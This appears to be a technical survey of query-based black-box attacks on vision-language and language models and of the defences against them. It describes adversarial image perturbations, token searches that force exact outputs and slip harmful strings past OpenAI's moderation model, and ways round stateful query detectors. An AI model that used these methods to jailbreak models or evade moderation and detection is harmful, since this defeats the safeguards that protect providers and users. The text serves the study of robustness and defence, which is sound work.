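Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, perturbed images and used a similarity score to try to make models describe a photograph as something else, chosen in advance. They paired photographs from ImageNet with unrelated captions from another dataset and allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They attacked six open models with 224 million to 14 billion weights, treating each as a service that accepts an image and returns text.

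The attack has two stages. The first uses only a surrogate, which is CLIP or a similar model. An image generator generates a picture from the target caption, and 100 steps along the surrogate's true gradient then change the photograph so that its features resemble those of the picture. This stage takes less than a second per image.

The second stage queries the target model. If $f(x)$ is the model's description of image $x$, $c$ is the target caption and $g$ is a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of length 1, the score is

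$$\Phi(x) = g(f(x))^{\top} g(c).$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the two sentences' embeddings, which is 1 if the encoder gives them the same embedding. Zhao and colleagues estimate its gradient over the pixels with forward differences along 100 Gaussian probes, then raise or lower each pixel by one brightness level according to the sign of its estimated derivative. Eight steps take 808 queries, including one per step for the unperturbed image.

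The table gives the similarity between the model's description and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders:

| Model | Original photograph | After the surrogate stage | After the query stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
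| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Unrelated sentences score about 0.4 to 0.46, so LLaVA's score of 0.542 is modest. In the published failures, the reply falls somewhere between the photograph's true content and the target.

The query stage helped on every model, and most on Img2Prompt, where the surrogate had achieved almost nothing. This is better evidence that the gradient estimate is useful than success in an attack where any wrong answer counts, because random noise can garble a description but will rarely push it towards one particular sentence. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't run a random-direction control, and they measured success with the same kind of encoder that supplied the score.

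The gradient estimate must have been rough. With 100 probes, its typical cosine with the true gradient is 0.026 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and 0.015 for one of 384 × 384, even if the score is smooth. The probe scale was 8 brightness levels, equal to the total change permitted and eight times the step size. Large probes make sense for this score because small ones would rarely change the description.

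The attack's probes may also be large enough to undo some of its progress. When Zhao and colleagues added noise to a finished adversarial image, a standard deviation of 0.025 was enough to bring back part of the true description. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in that test, this is about 6 levels, which is smaller than the attack's probes. Many perturbed images would then score lower than the current one whichever way the probe points. Using the probes' average score as the baseline would have removed this shared drop.

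Zhao and colleagues also divided the permitted pixel change between the two stages in various ways on UniDiffuser, and a combination worked better than either stage alone. But later attacks on commercial models have mostly developed the surrogate stage. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with surrogates alone. Their method, M-Attack, matches random crops of the image to random crops of a target picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a different group from the 2023 one, tested it on newer models with a limit of 16 levels per pixel and 100 image pairs:

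| Surrogate-only attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of the 2023 attack | 0–2% | 1–3% | 1–2% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |

The improvement in M-Attack-V2 comes largely from averaging. Successive crops gave surrogate gradients that were almost at right angles to each other, because a small shift of the picture changes the contents of every patch in a vision transformer. Averaging the gradients of $K$ crops limits the variance to

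$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for one crop and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the crops' errors. The first term shrinks just as it does when one averages over independent probes. The second doesn't, so extra crops help less once their errors overlap. These gradients are exact, but they belong to the wrong model, and no amount of averaging corrects that.

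Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) found in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* that estimated gradients over pixels can also weaken a model's safety training, based on tests of three open models.

### Choosing among candidate texts

When the input has to be text, most query-based methods give up on gradients. They generate variants of the current text, score each one, and keep the best. Hayase and colleagues worked this way, starting from an earlier attack that uses the true gradient to predict how each possible token swap would change the score:

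$$\Phi(e') - \Phi(e) \approx \nabla\Phi(e)^{\top}(e' - e),$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the present token and $e'$ that of its replacement. The prediction assumes that the score is nearly linear all the way from one token to the other. A swap is a long jump, so the assumption often fails, and the earlier attack uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on the shortlisted texts to find the one that really scores best.

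Hayase and colleagues replaced the gradient with a surrogate's scores in one version of the attack and dropped it entirely in another. On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, a better search strategy halved the number of queries when the attack used true gradients. With the same strategy and random swaps, the attack outperformed the original by about 30%. True gradients were useful, but the better search more than made up for losing them. A gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.01 would help far less than a true gradient.

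Selection suits text because every query tests a possible final answer, as in random search on images, and because only a few of the candidates need to be good. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token passage has about 640,000 variants that differ in one token. If 5% of them improve the score, a random batch of 32 has an 81% chance of containing at least one improvement.

Noise also does less harm, because the search doesn't divide the difference in scores by a small $\mu$. Hayase and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 the same query 1,000 times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst candidates that their search kept usually differed in score by at least 3, so the noise would rarely have changed which of the two scored higher.

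Querying the target model clearly helped. In a test of making Vicuna 7B output an exact string, texts optimised only on the larger Vicuna 13B never succeeded, while 38.8% succeeded when the search used Vicuna 7B's own scores to choose between candidates. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was 86%, at a cost of up to 20 cents per string. However, 28% of the strings needed no search because a well-chosen starting text was enough, and random starting texts succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings. Against OpenAI's moderation model, 91.4% of harmful strings with 20 added tokens escaped every flag after ten rounds, but 34% escaped with nothing added.

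### Services that return only text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the target model could provide the score itself, in words. They first had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, rate its confidence that a picture contained a dog while an attack gradually altered the picture. The ratings were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, so most small improvements didn't change the rating.

Comparisons worked better. Zhang and colleagues showed the model two versions of a picture and asked which was less likely to contain the object. They checked the answers against the model's internal scores. The model wrongly chose the new version only when the two scores were close. It more often rejected a new version that was better, which only slows the search. They then ran Square Attack with these answers in place of the classifier's margin.

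The test used 57 ImageNet photographs. For each one, the attack could make up to 1,000 queries and change each pixel by up to 32 levels, four times the limit in the 2023 captioning attack. An attack succeeded if the model then denied that the object was present.

| Model | Comparisons only | Surrogate only | Surrogate, then comparisons | Log-probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
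| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | Unavailable |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | Unavailable |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | Unavailable |
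| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | Unavailable |

So a service that returns only text leaks a usable signal, but surrogates alone did better than comparisons alone on nine of the ten models. The comparisons were most useful as a second stage, especially on Claude Opus 4, where they doubled the success rate. Each photograph accounts for 1.8 percentage points, so several of the smaller gains amount to one or two photographs.

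Only the three Qwen models in the table support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are easier to attack in this way. The smallest of the three chose the first picture whatever the order, so its answers carried no information. The results for the two Llama models differ by a single photograph, Claude Haiku 3.5 was more vulnerable than the larger Claude Opus 4, and GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable than GPT-5 mini. The Llama 90B result is also odd, because log-probabilities contain more information than comparisons but led to fewer successes.

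A control that accepted or rejected each change at random would show how much the answers contributed. Some of the successes may come from hiding the object, since the changes are visible at 32 levels per pixel. In one published log, GPT-5 mini's explanation of its choices cited coloured patches that covered the fish in the picture.

In principle, the comparisons could supply the signs for a gradient estimate, as in Sign-OPT. But a gradient estimate needs reliable answers about small differences, and those are the comparisons the model gets wrong.

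## Steering a language model through its prompt embeddings

Researchers first used queries to optimise embeddings when adapting a model to a task. Prompt tuning puts a few dozen adjustable vectors in front of every input and trains them on labelled examples, without changing the model's weights. This normally requires backpropagation, but *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) used only queries, assuming a service that accepts embeddings and returns a score for each possible label.

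They placed 50 vectors in front of the inputs to RoBERTa-large, a language model with an embedding width of 1,024, which gave them 51,200 numbers to adjust. That was too many for the optimisers they had in mind, so they searched over a vector $z$ of only 500 numbers and converted it to a prompt with a fixed random matrix $A$:

$$p = p_0 + A z .$$

The optimiser was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts both the centre and the shape of its Gaussian. It proposed 20 candidates at a time and used 8,000 queries in all. With a few labelled examples per class, the tuned prompt beat handwritten prompts, as well as prompt tuning and full fine-tuning with true gradients.

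The search probably worked because so many different prompts solve the task that even a random 500-dimensional subspace contains some of them. It can't have followed the full gradient closely, because such a subspace contains only about 1% of the gradient's squared length. Sun and colleagues chose such a small space because fine-tuning can also succeed while adjusting only a few hundred numbers.

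*Unlocking Black-Box Prompt Tuning Efficiency via Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the evolution strategy with finite-difference gradient estimates and adds clipping and momentum. It reports better results and faster convergence than earlier black-box methods, and attributes the speed to the prompt space's low effective dimension. *ZIP* applies similar ideas to vision-language models and reports 48% better query efficiency than the best alternative.

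All of these methods tune one prompt for a whole task, so a prompt that took thousands of queries to tune can be reused many times. In their three 2026 studies, Saglam and Kalogerias instead optimise the embeddings of each prompt when it arrives. In the two studies that aim at safer text, they usually have only a few dozen queries per prompt.

### Less toxic continuations

The detoxification study, which Saglam and Kalogerias published at ICML, used four models without safety training. Each model generated three 20-token continuations of each prompt at a temperature of 0.1. A prompt counted as toxic if Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5. The search took up to ten steps, with 16 probes per step on Llama 3.1 8B and eight on the other models, and stopped once the score fell below 0.5.

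The table gives results for the 1,199 toxicity-provoking prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the continuation is under a larger model from the same family, so lower values mean more fluent text.

| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 0.3% | 4.13 | 5.53 | 3.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 6.0% | 3.54 | 5.21 | 3.15 |
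| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 0.3% | 4.28 | 4.20 | 1.63 |

The strongest general competitor was RAD, which uses a trained reward model to make toxic tokens less likely as the model writes. On GPT-2 Large, at about the same perplexity as the embedding method, 12% of the prompts still led to toxic text with RAD. At a stronger setting, RAD had a lower average maximum toxicity than the embedding method (0.134 against 0.156), but 4.6% of the prompts still led to toxic text and perplexity rose to 7.21. The toxic rate favors the embedding method because its search continues on each prompt until the score crosses the threshold used to calculate that rate.

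Perspective steered the search and also graded the result, so Saglam and Kalogerias graded the same continuations again with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. They compared their method with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity. The figures are average maximum toxicity:

| Model | Embeddings, Perspective | RAD, Perspective | Embeddings, Detoxify | RAD, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
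| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |

Toxicity also falls when measured with Detoxify, since the unmodified models score about as high on it as on Perspective. The advantage over RAD is less certain. With Detoxify, which was not used in the search, the advantage shrinks from 25% to 6% on GPT-2 Large but grows on Qwen3-4B.

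The search took an average of 2.9 to 9.0 seconds per prompt, compared with about one second for RAD. The medians were lower, at 1.6 to 3.3 seconds, because a few difficult prompts took most of the time.

When Saglam and Kalogerias replaced each optimised embedding with the nearest real token, they got the original prompt back every time. They call the change sub-lexical and describe the result as striking. A short random step would probably give the same result, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it hardly moves an embedding towards any particular other token.

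### Fewer harmful replies

The safety study used five safety-trained chat models. The models wrote 128 tokens per reply, and OpenAI's moderation service scored each reply in 13 categories. The search used eight probes per step and stopped when the highest category score fell below 0.1, or after ten steps. The table shows how many prompts led to replies that the service flagged as harmful, out of 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 400 direct requests from HarmBench.

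| Model | WildJailbreak before | After | HarmBench before | After | Average steps (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 | 5.7 |

Saglam and Kalogerias suggest two possible reasons for the failures on Gemma. Its embeddings have fewer dimensions, which may leave too little room to find a harmless direction nearby, or its safety training may be too weak for a nearby harmless reply to exist. They conclude that the method amplifies safety training but can't fully replace it. On WildJailbreak, the search took 12 to 28 seconds for each prompt that needed it. They report that only 218 of the 2,000 prompts needed it on Llama.

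They compared the method with three other defences on Llama:

| Defence | What it does | Flagged, WildJailbreak | Flagged, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 218 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | Swaps random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 122 | 13 |
| AdaSteer | Shifts internal activations along directions learned from example prompts | 85 | 22 |
| RESTA | Adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of ten copies and takes a majority vote | 199 | 25 |
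| Embedding search | Follows the estimated gradient of the moderation score | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is unfair because only the embedding search can use the moderation service's scores to try again. A fairer baseline would generate ten replies by any method and return the one with the lowest score. This takes about as much computation as one step of the search, which also scores ten replies: the original, eight perturbed ones and the new one.

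A defence can also score well by making the model refuse everything. Saglam and Kalogerias checked for this with 210 harmless prompts written to look like attacks, and the average moderation score didn't rise on any model. But the moderation score measures harm, not helpfulness, so a needless refusal would pass this check. The stopping rule is better protection because it leaves a prompt untouched if the first reply already scores below 0.1. For harmless prompts whose first reply scores higher, Saglam and Kalogerias don't report how often the new reply still answers the question.

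The score may also be too high for a refusal that repeats the harmful request, so some of the flagged replies could have been refusals from the start.

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the reversed method's failure to produce harmful replies partly to low starting scores. They also suggest that safety training surrounds ordinary prompts with a broad region of refusals, so small random probes would not reach the narrow regions where known jailbreaks succeed. They give no success rates for these attempts.

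### More confidence in worked examples

The in-context learning study doesn't use an outside scorer. Its prompts contain between 3 and 31 worked examples of a task followed by a new case, and the model has to infer the rule. The score measures how well the model predicts the answers in the worked examples, which are already in the prompt:

$$\Phi = 0.6\,C + 0.3\,R + 0.1\,G .$$

$C$ is the model's average confidence in the examples' answers. Its confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the answer's tokens, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.6. $R$ is the tenth percentile of all the answer tokens' probabilities, so it is low if some of them are very unlikely under the model. $G$ is higher when confidence grows from one example to the next. All three require log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt.

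Saglam and Kalogerias tested this on ICLEval, a benchmark of 2,040 prompts in 12 tasks such as removing duplicates from a list or converting between formats. Random strings replace factual content so that the model can't answer from memory. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average steps | Model runs per prompt |
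|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 48 | about 810 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.72 | 60 | about 540 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 34 | about 310 |

No model got worse on any of the 12 tasks. The largest gain was in checking formats, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Accuracy on the two tasks that only require copying from the prompt didn't change on any model, even though the confidence score rose.

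The gains are modest, and the p-value of 0.038 that Saglam and Kalogerias report for Qwen doesn't match its accuracies. Those accuracies imply a net gain of about 140 correct answers among 2,040 prompts, which would give a p-value below 0.005 no matter how many individual answers changed. Either the evidence for Qwen is stronger than they claim, or the accuracies are wrong.

Other methods can help more than the embedding search where they apply. On the format-checking task, Gemma scored 0.85 with DEmO, which has the model process each worked example separately. The embedding search left Gemma at 0.07 because the starting scores were too low for the search to begin.

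Tasks with larger increases in confidence tended to have larger gains in accuracy on Llama and Gemma, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant on Qwen. On a true-or-false task, Qwen's confidence rose a lot, but its accuracy rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. Saglam and Kalogerias think the search had begun to overfit to the form of the answers.

### Is the estimated direction responsible?

With eight probes on a 126-token prompt, the estimate is 89.8 degrees from the true gradient. Short prompts are only slightly better. A ten-token prompt on GPT-2 Large has 12,800 adjustable numbers, so the estimate is still about 88.6 degrees off. A direction this far from the gradient may be no better than a random one.

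For Llama in the safety study, one can work out how much the gradient could have contributed. A step of length 1.3 with a cosine of 0.0039 moves the prompt about 0.005 along the gradient. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the steepest slope its smoothed version can have is that of a sudden jump from 1 to 0, blurred by Gaussian noise of scale $\mu$. That slope is about $0.4/\mu$, or 4 for $\mu = 0.1$. The most that following the gradient can take off the smoothed score in one step is therefore

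$$1.3 \times 0.0039 \times \frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.02 .$$

The actual drop was far larger, with the average score over all 2,000 prompts falling from 0.106 to 0.012. If only 218 prompts changed, their scores fell by about 0.86 on average, nearly always in a single step. A low effective dimension doesn't explain the difference, because it doesn't improve the angle.

The unsmoothed score could still jump if the prompt were within 0.005 of a sharp boundary, but then random steps would often cross it too. For the median WildJailbreak prompt on Llama, most of the effect must come from the part of the step perpendicular to the gradient.

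The same limit is 0.07 to 0.09 per step for Qwen3 14B, Phi and Gemma, and 0.28 for GPT-OSS, where the probes were much smaller. In the detoxification study, it is about 0.15 for a ten-token prompt on GPT-2 Large, where runs took three steps on average. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out the gradient as the explanation in that study.

Saglam and Kalogerias answer the general objection by arguing that a rough direction is enough. In the detoxification study, they hypothesise that lowering toxicity doesn't require an exact gradient, and they cite earlier work that succeeded with a single probe. In the safety study, they varied the number of probes from 1 to 32. Llama's results hardly changed, and Gemma's improved slightly with more probes. They argue that even one probe can give a good enough direction because they believe a broad safe region lies nearby.

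With one probe, however, the scores determine only whether the normalised step goes forwards or backwards along a random vector. If one probe works as well as 32, which should give a cosine more than five times as large, the accuracy of the direction doesn't matter much. The in-context learning study also suggests this, since two probes gave the same accuracy as eight on 8 of the 12 tasks. A broad safe region would explain these results, but it would also make many random steps succeed.

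Repeated attempts could explain the rest of the search's success. Suppose each step has a fixed 48% chance of producing a safe reply, whatever its direction. The search would then take 2.1 steps on average, as it did on Qwen3 14B. It would fail ten times in a row on only about one prompt in 700, so we would expect none of the 165 flagged prompts to remain. A fixed chance of 15% would leave about a fifth of the prompts unsolved after ten steps and take 5.4 steps on average. This is close to the result on Gemma, where 21% of the flagged prompts remained and the average was 5.7 steps.

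Given this match, a count of zero flagged replies is weak evidence that the estimated direction was accurate. The match doesn't prove that the steps were random, since a useful but noisy gradient could give similar numbers. Most of the selection comes from the stopping rule. The safety method also returns the best-scoring point it has visited, but that matters only when no point scores below 0.1. The detoxification method returns the last point instead.

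None of the three papers reports a random-direction control, which would settle whether any disturbance makes the model safe. The closest comparison is RESTA, which adds undirected noise and removed only 19 of Llama's 218 flagged replies. This counts against the idea that any disturbance is enough. But RESTA's noise moved each token over 40 times as far as a step of the search did, and its majority vote discards safe replies whenever they are in the minority, whereas a search that checks the score would keep them. SmoothLLM, which applies undirected noise to the prompt's characters, removed 96 of the 218.

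Some evidence suggests that the estimated direction itself helps. The detoxification study included BOLD, a set of 23,679 mostly harmless prompts. The study's algorithm takes one step before it first checks whether to stop, so nearly every BOLD prompt received exactly one step and kept the result. Average toxicity still fell on all four models, for example from 0.042 to 0.030 on GPT-2 Large and from 0.024 to 0.021 on Qwen3-4B, while perplexity hardly changed. Selection among repeated attempts can't explain this drop, but a random step might also make text slightly blander, so this result needs a control too.

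In theory, the method is most likely to work in the in-context learning study, which has a smooth score, no decoding noise and dozens of small steps. The search ended after five consecutive steps without improvement. If "improvement" means a new best score, random steps, equally likely to raise or lower the score, would have ended the search after about 10 steps on average. The actual averages were 34 to 60, which suggests that the estimates pointed toward higher scores. But if each step only had to beat the previous one, random steps would have lasted about 62 on average, and the step counts would not show whether the estimates helped.

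The missing experiment, which is easy to run, would replace the normalised estimate with a random vector of the same length and keep the step size, the limit of ten steps and the stopping rule. Random steps need no probes, so a second version could use the saved queries for more attempts. Reversing the estimated step on prompts whose replies are already harmful would also help. If the replies became safe just as often, the sign of the estimate would be irrelevant as well.

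### One scorer to steer, stop and grade

The safety study uses the same moderation service to compute the score differences for the gradient, to determine when the search ends, and to count the flagged replies afterwards. A search that stops at the first low score will sometimes stop at a score that is low by chance. It may also find replies that the service scores too low. Grading with the same service can reveal the first problem only if the model writes new replies for the grading, and it can't reveal the second.

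Judging by the published maximum scores, the graded replies may have been the ones that ended the search rather than fresh replies. After the search, the highest score on the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts was 0.099 for GPT-OSS, 0.100 for Qwen, 0.098 for Llama and 0.099 for Phi. All four models also stayed at or below 0.100 on HarmBench and on the harmless prompts. The search stops at 0.1, so grading the replies that ended it would be expected to produce these maxima. With fresh replies to thousands of prompts, at least a few scores would probably have exceeded that threshold, even at a temperature of 0.1.

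The detoxification study has stronger evidence because it checked its results with Detoxify. Its test at a temperature of 1.0 adds support, since a single lucky reply can't account for 25 non-toxic samples per prompt. The safety study has no second grader and no measure of fluency, so garbled text would count as a success if the service found nothing harmful in it. It also grades only the first 128 tokens, so it can miss replies that become harmful later.

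In-context learning avoids the problem almost entirely. The search uses the model's confidence to choose its direction and when to stop, but the final answer is graded against the correct one. This separate grade showed where confidence rose but accuracy didn't, as on the copying tasks. A safety study could get the same protection by having human raters or an unrelated classifier judge fresh, full-length replies.

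## Defences against repeated querying

Gradient estimation depends on small differences between the scores of nearby inputs. A provider can obscure those differences by adding noise to the scores or returning coarser outputs, or it can reject queries that cluster together. Query limits and prices also restrict how many queries an attacker can make.

### Random noise

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise of scale $\nu$ to every input before the model processes it. The attacker's forward difference becomes

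$$\frac{\Phi(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-\Phi(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are noise vectors that the attacker doesn't know. If the model is nearly linear at this scale, the noise changes each score by about $\nu\|\nabla\Phi\|$, while the probe changes it by about $\mu\|\nabla\Phi\|$. The gradient cancels from the noise ratio, which leaves $s = 2\nu^2/\mu^2$. For central differences, whose two points lie twice as far apart, it is $\nu^2/(2\mu^2)$.

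The attacker needs $1+s$ times as many probes to match their accuracy without the defence. In the attack by Ilyas and colleagues on Inception-v3, each step used 25 central-difference pairs with $\mu = 0.001$. With defensive noise of scale 0.02, $s$ is 200 and the typical cosine drops from 0.0097 to 0.0007. Restoring the original cosine takes about 5,000 pairs per step, which would raise the median number of queries per attack from 11,550 to 2.3 million.

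An attacker can avoid most of this effect by using larger probes. With $\mu = 0.02$, $s$ is only 0.5. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Qin and colleagues, noise of scale 0.01 stopped almost no attacks once the probes had the same scale. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) had reported that even a little noise neutralises most query-based attacks, but Qin and colleagues object that this overestimates the protection because the attacker can enlarge the probes. However, curvature distorts the slopes measured with larger probes. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the attack's failure rate from 5% to 23%.

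The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers, which reduces independent noise. By the earlier formulas, spending the same queries on new probes should work better. The ImageNet results are consistent with this. With 10,000 queries in total, the attack failed on 76% of images without averaging and on 78% when it averaged ten answers per point. With 100,000 queries, averaging lowered the failure rate to 69%. Averaging helped Square Attack much more, reducing its failure rate from 35% to 17% with 10,000 queries. Square Attack acts on single comparisons, so one wrong answer can make it keep a bad change.

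In the next test, on ResNet-50, Qin and colleagues chose the probe size and number of repeats that worked best for each attack. The last three columns give failure rates within 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Ilyas and colleagues | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Noise, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
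| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Adding noise alone lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, and Square Attack still succeeds on 90% of the images. Adversarial training or fine-tuning on noisy images makes the model less sensitive to noise, so the defender can add more.

A provider can add noise to the reported score without changing the predicted class. The noise could be fixed for each input so that an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query, but the attacker could still average it out by using new probes.

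### Coarser outputs

Rounding the scores can hide the effect of a small probe completely, so the attacker has to use larger ones. Adding noise to the input as well can undermine the rounding, because the noise sometimes pushes the score across a rounding boundary and the average of many rounded answers then changes gradually with the input. Ilyas and colleagues relied on the same effect in their label-only attack, which needed far more queries than the version with full probabilities but still usually succeeded. Qin and colleagues raise a related objection to defences that take a majority vote over many noisy copies, since the vote requires extra computation from the provider and gives the attacker a more accurate estimate.

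Language-model providers have restricted their outputs too. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't return log-probabilities or accept a custom temperature. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get log-probabilities from those older models by switching reasoning off, but reasoning can't be switched off in Astra. Anthropic doesn't return log-probabilities for Claude either. On Google's developer forum, a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* said that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. This doesn't establish whether Google's own interface returns them.

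Without log-probabilities, an attacker loses the smoothest score available. Because the temperature is fixed, the attacker also can't reduce the noise from random decoding. In the earlier example of replies that score either 0 or 0.9, this noise was 32 times as large as the change a probe caused. That makes $s$ about 1,000, so the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many probes.

OpenAI doesn't explain the restrictions in its changelog, and it may mainly want to protect the model's architecture. But it has made another score easier to get. Since June 2026, a single request can return a reply together with moderation scores for the prompt and the reply, so one request is a complete query of $h(f(x))$.

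### Detecting clusters of queries

Two Gaussian probes around the same input are typically $\mu\sqrt{2n}$ apart. In the Inception-v3 attack this distance is 0.73, spread over 268,203 pixel values, which is far less than the distance between two unrelated photographs. A detector that rejects such close queries forces the attacker to use a larger $\mu$, which raises the bound $\mu L\sqrt n$ on the curvature bias.

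*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual stateful defence, in which the provider stores past queries, reduces each one to a set of features, and acts when a new query is too similar to an old one.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) use a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers. They train it to produce similar numbers for an image and for shifted, rotated or brightened copies of it. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is too small, the provider cancels the account and clears its history. Chen et al. set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images would trigger it.

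The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took an average of 325,200 queries per success and triggered 6,377 detections, or one every 51 queries. The test needs 50 neighbours, so it can't detect an attack sooner. The attack succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed thousands of accounts to attack a single image.

This protection depends on accounts being expensive. Because the detector clears the history after each alarm, it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the detector when attackers continued from another account.

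Blacklight itself compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects individual queries:

1. It rounds the pixel values to steps of 50 brightness levels and lays the image out as one long row of numbers.
2. It converts every stretch of 50 numbers (20 for some smaller images) into a hash, a code that changes completely if any number in the stretch changes. A secret value goes into the calculation, so attackers can't compute the codes themselves.
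3. It keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It rejects the query if more than 25 codes match those of an earlier query.

A probe with $\mu = 0.001$ moves each pixel by about a quarter of a brightness level. After rounding, roughly three quarters of the stretches of pixels are identical in any two such probes, which is enough for the defence to match them.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, and it caught those that estimate gradients after 2 to 7 queries on average. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images caused a false alarm. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who know how a detector works have since lowered detection rates.

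The false-alarm rate also depends on the traffic. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave Blacklight 100 sequences of stills from fixed cameras. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Tuning removed these false alarms but reduced detected attacks from 100 out of 100 to 53 and 41. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes such false alarms, and the weakness against adaptive attackers, to comparing queries one pair at a time.

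Lee and colleagues add a second test, based on the class probabilities that the model returned for a run of similar queries. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose each query, so successive probabilities tend to be correlated, while those for camera stills should not be. On each dataset, the two tests together flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones.

One of the three harmless groups consisted of copies of a single image with independent Gaussian noise, just like a batch of Gaussian probes. None of the evaluated attacks used such probes to estimate a gradient from scores. Any correlation would have to come from the movement between steps, so the detector may need more queries to catch a Gaussian-probe attack.

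### Detectors for language-model services

A detector for repeated text queries has to recognise rewordings. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system built to stop users from extracting an application's hidden instructions. It represents each query as a vector and links it to the most similar earlier query in the same session, if the two are similar enough. Linked queries form clusters, but ordinary conversations about one topic do too, so AdvGuard uses a small neural network to assess whether a cluster's pattern of links looks like an attack.

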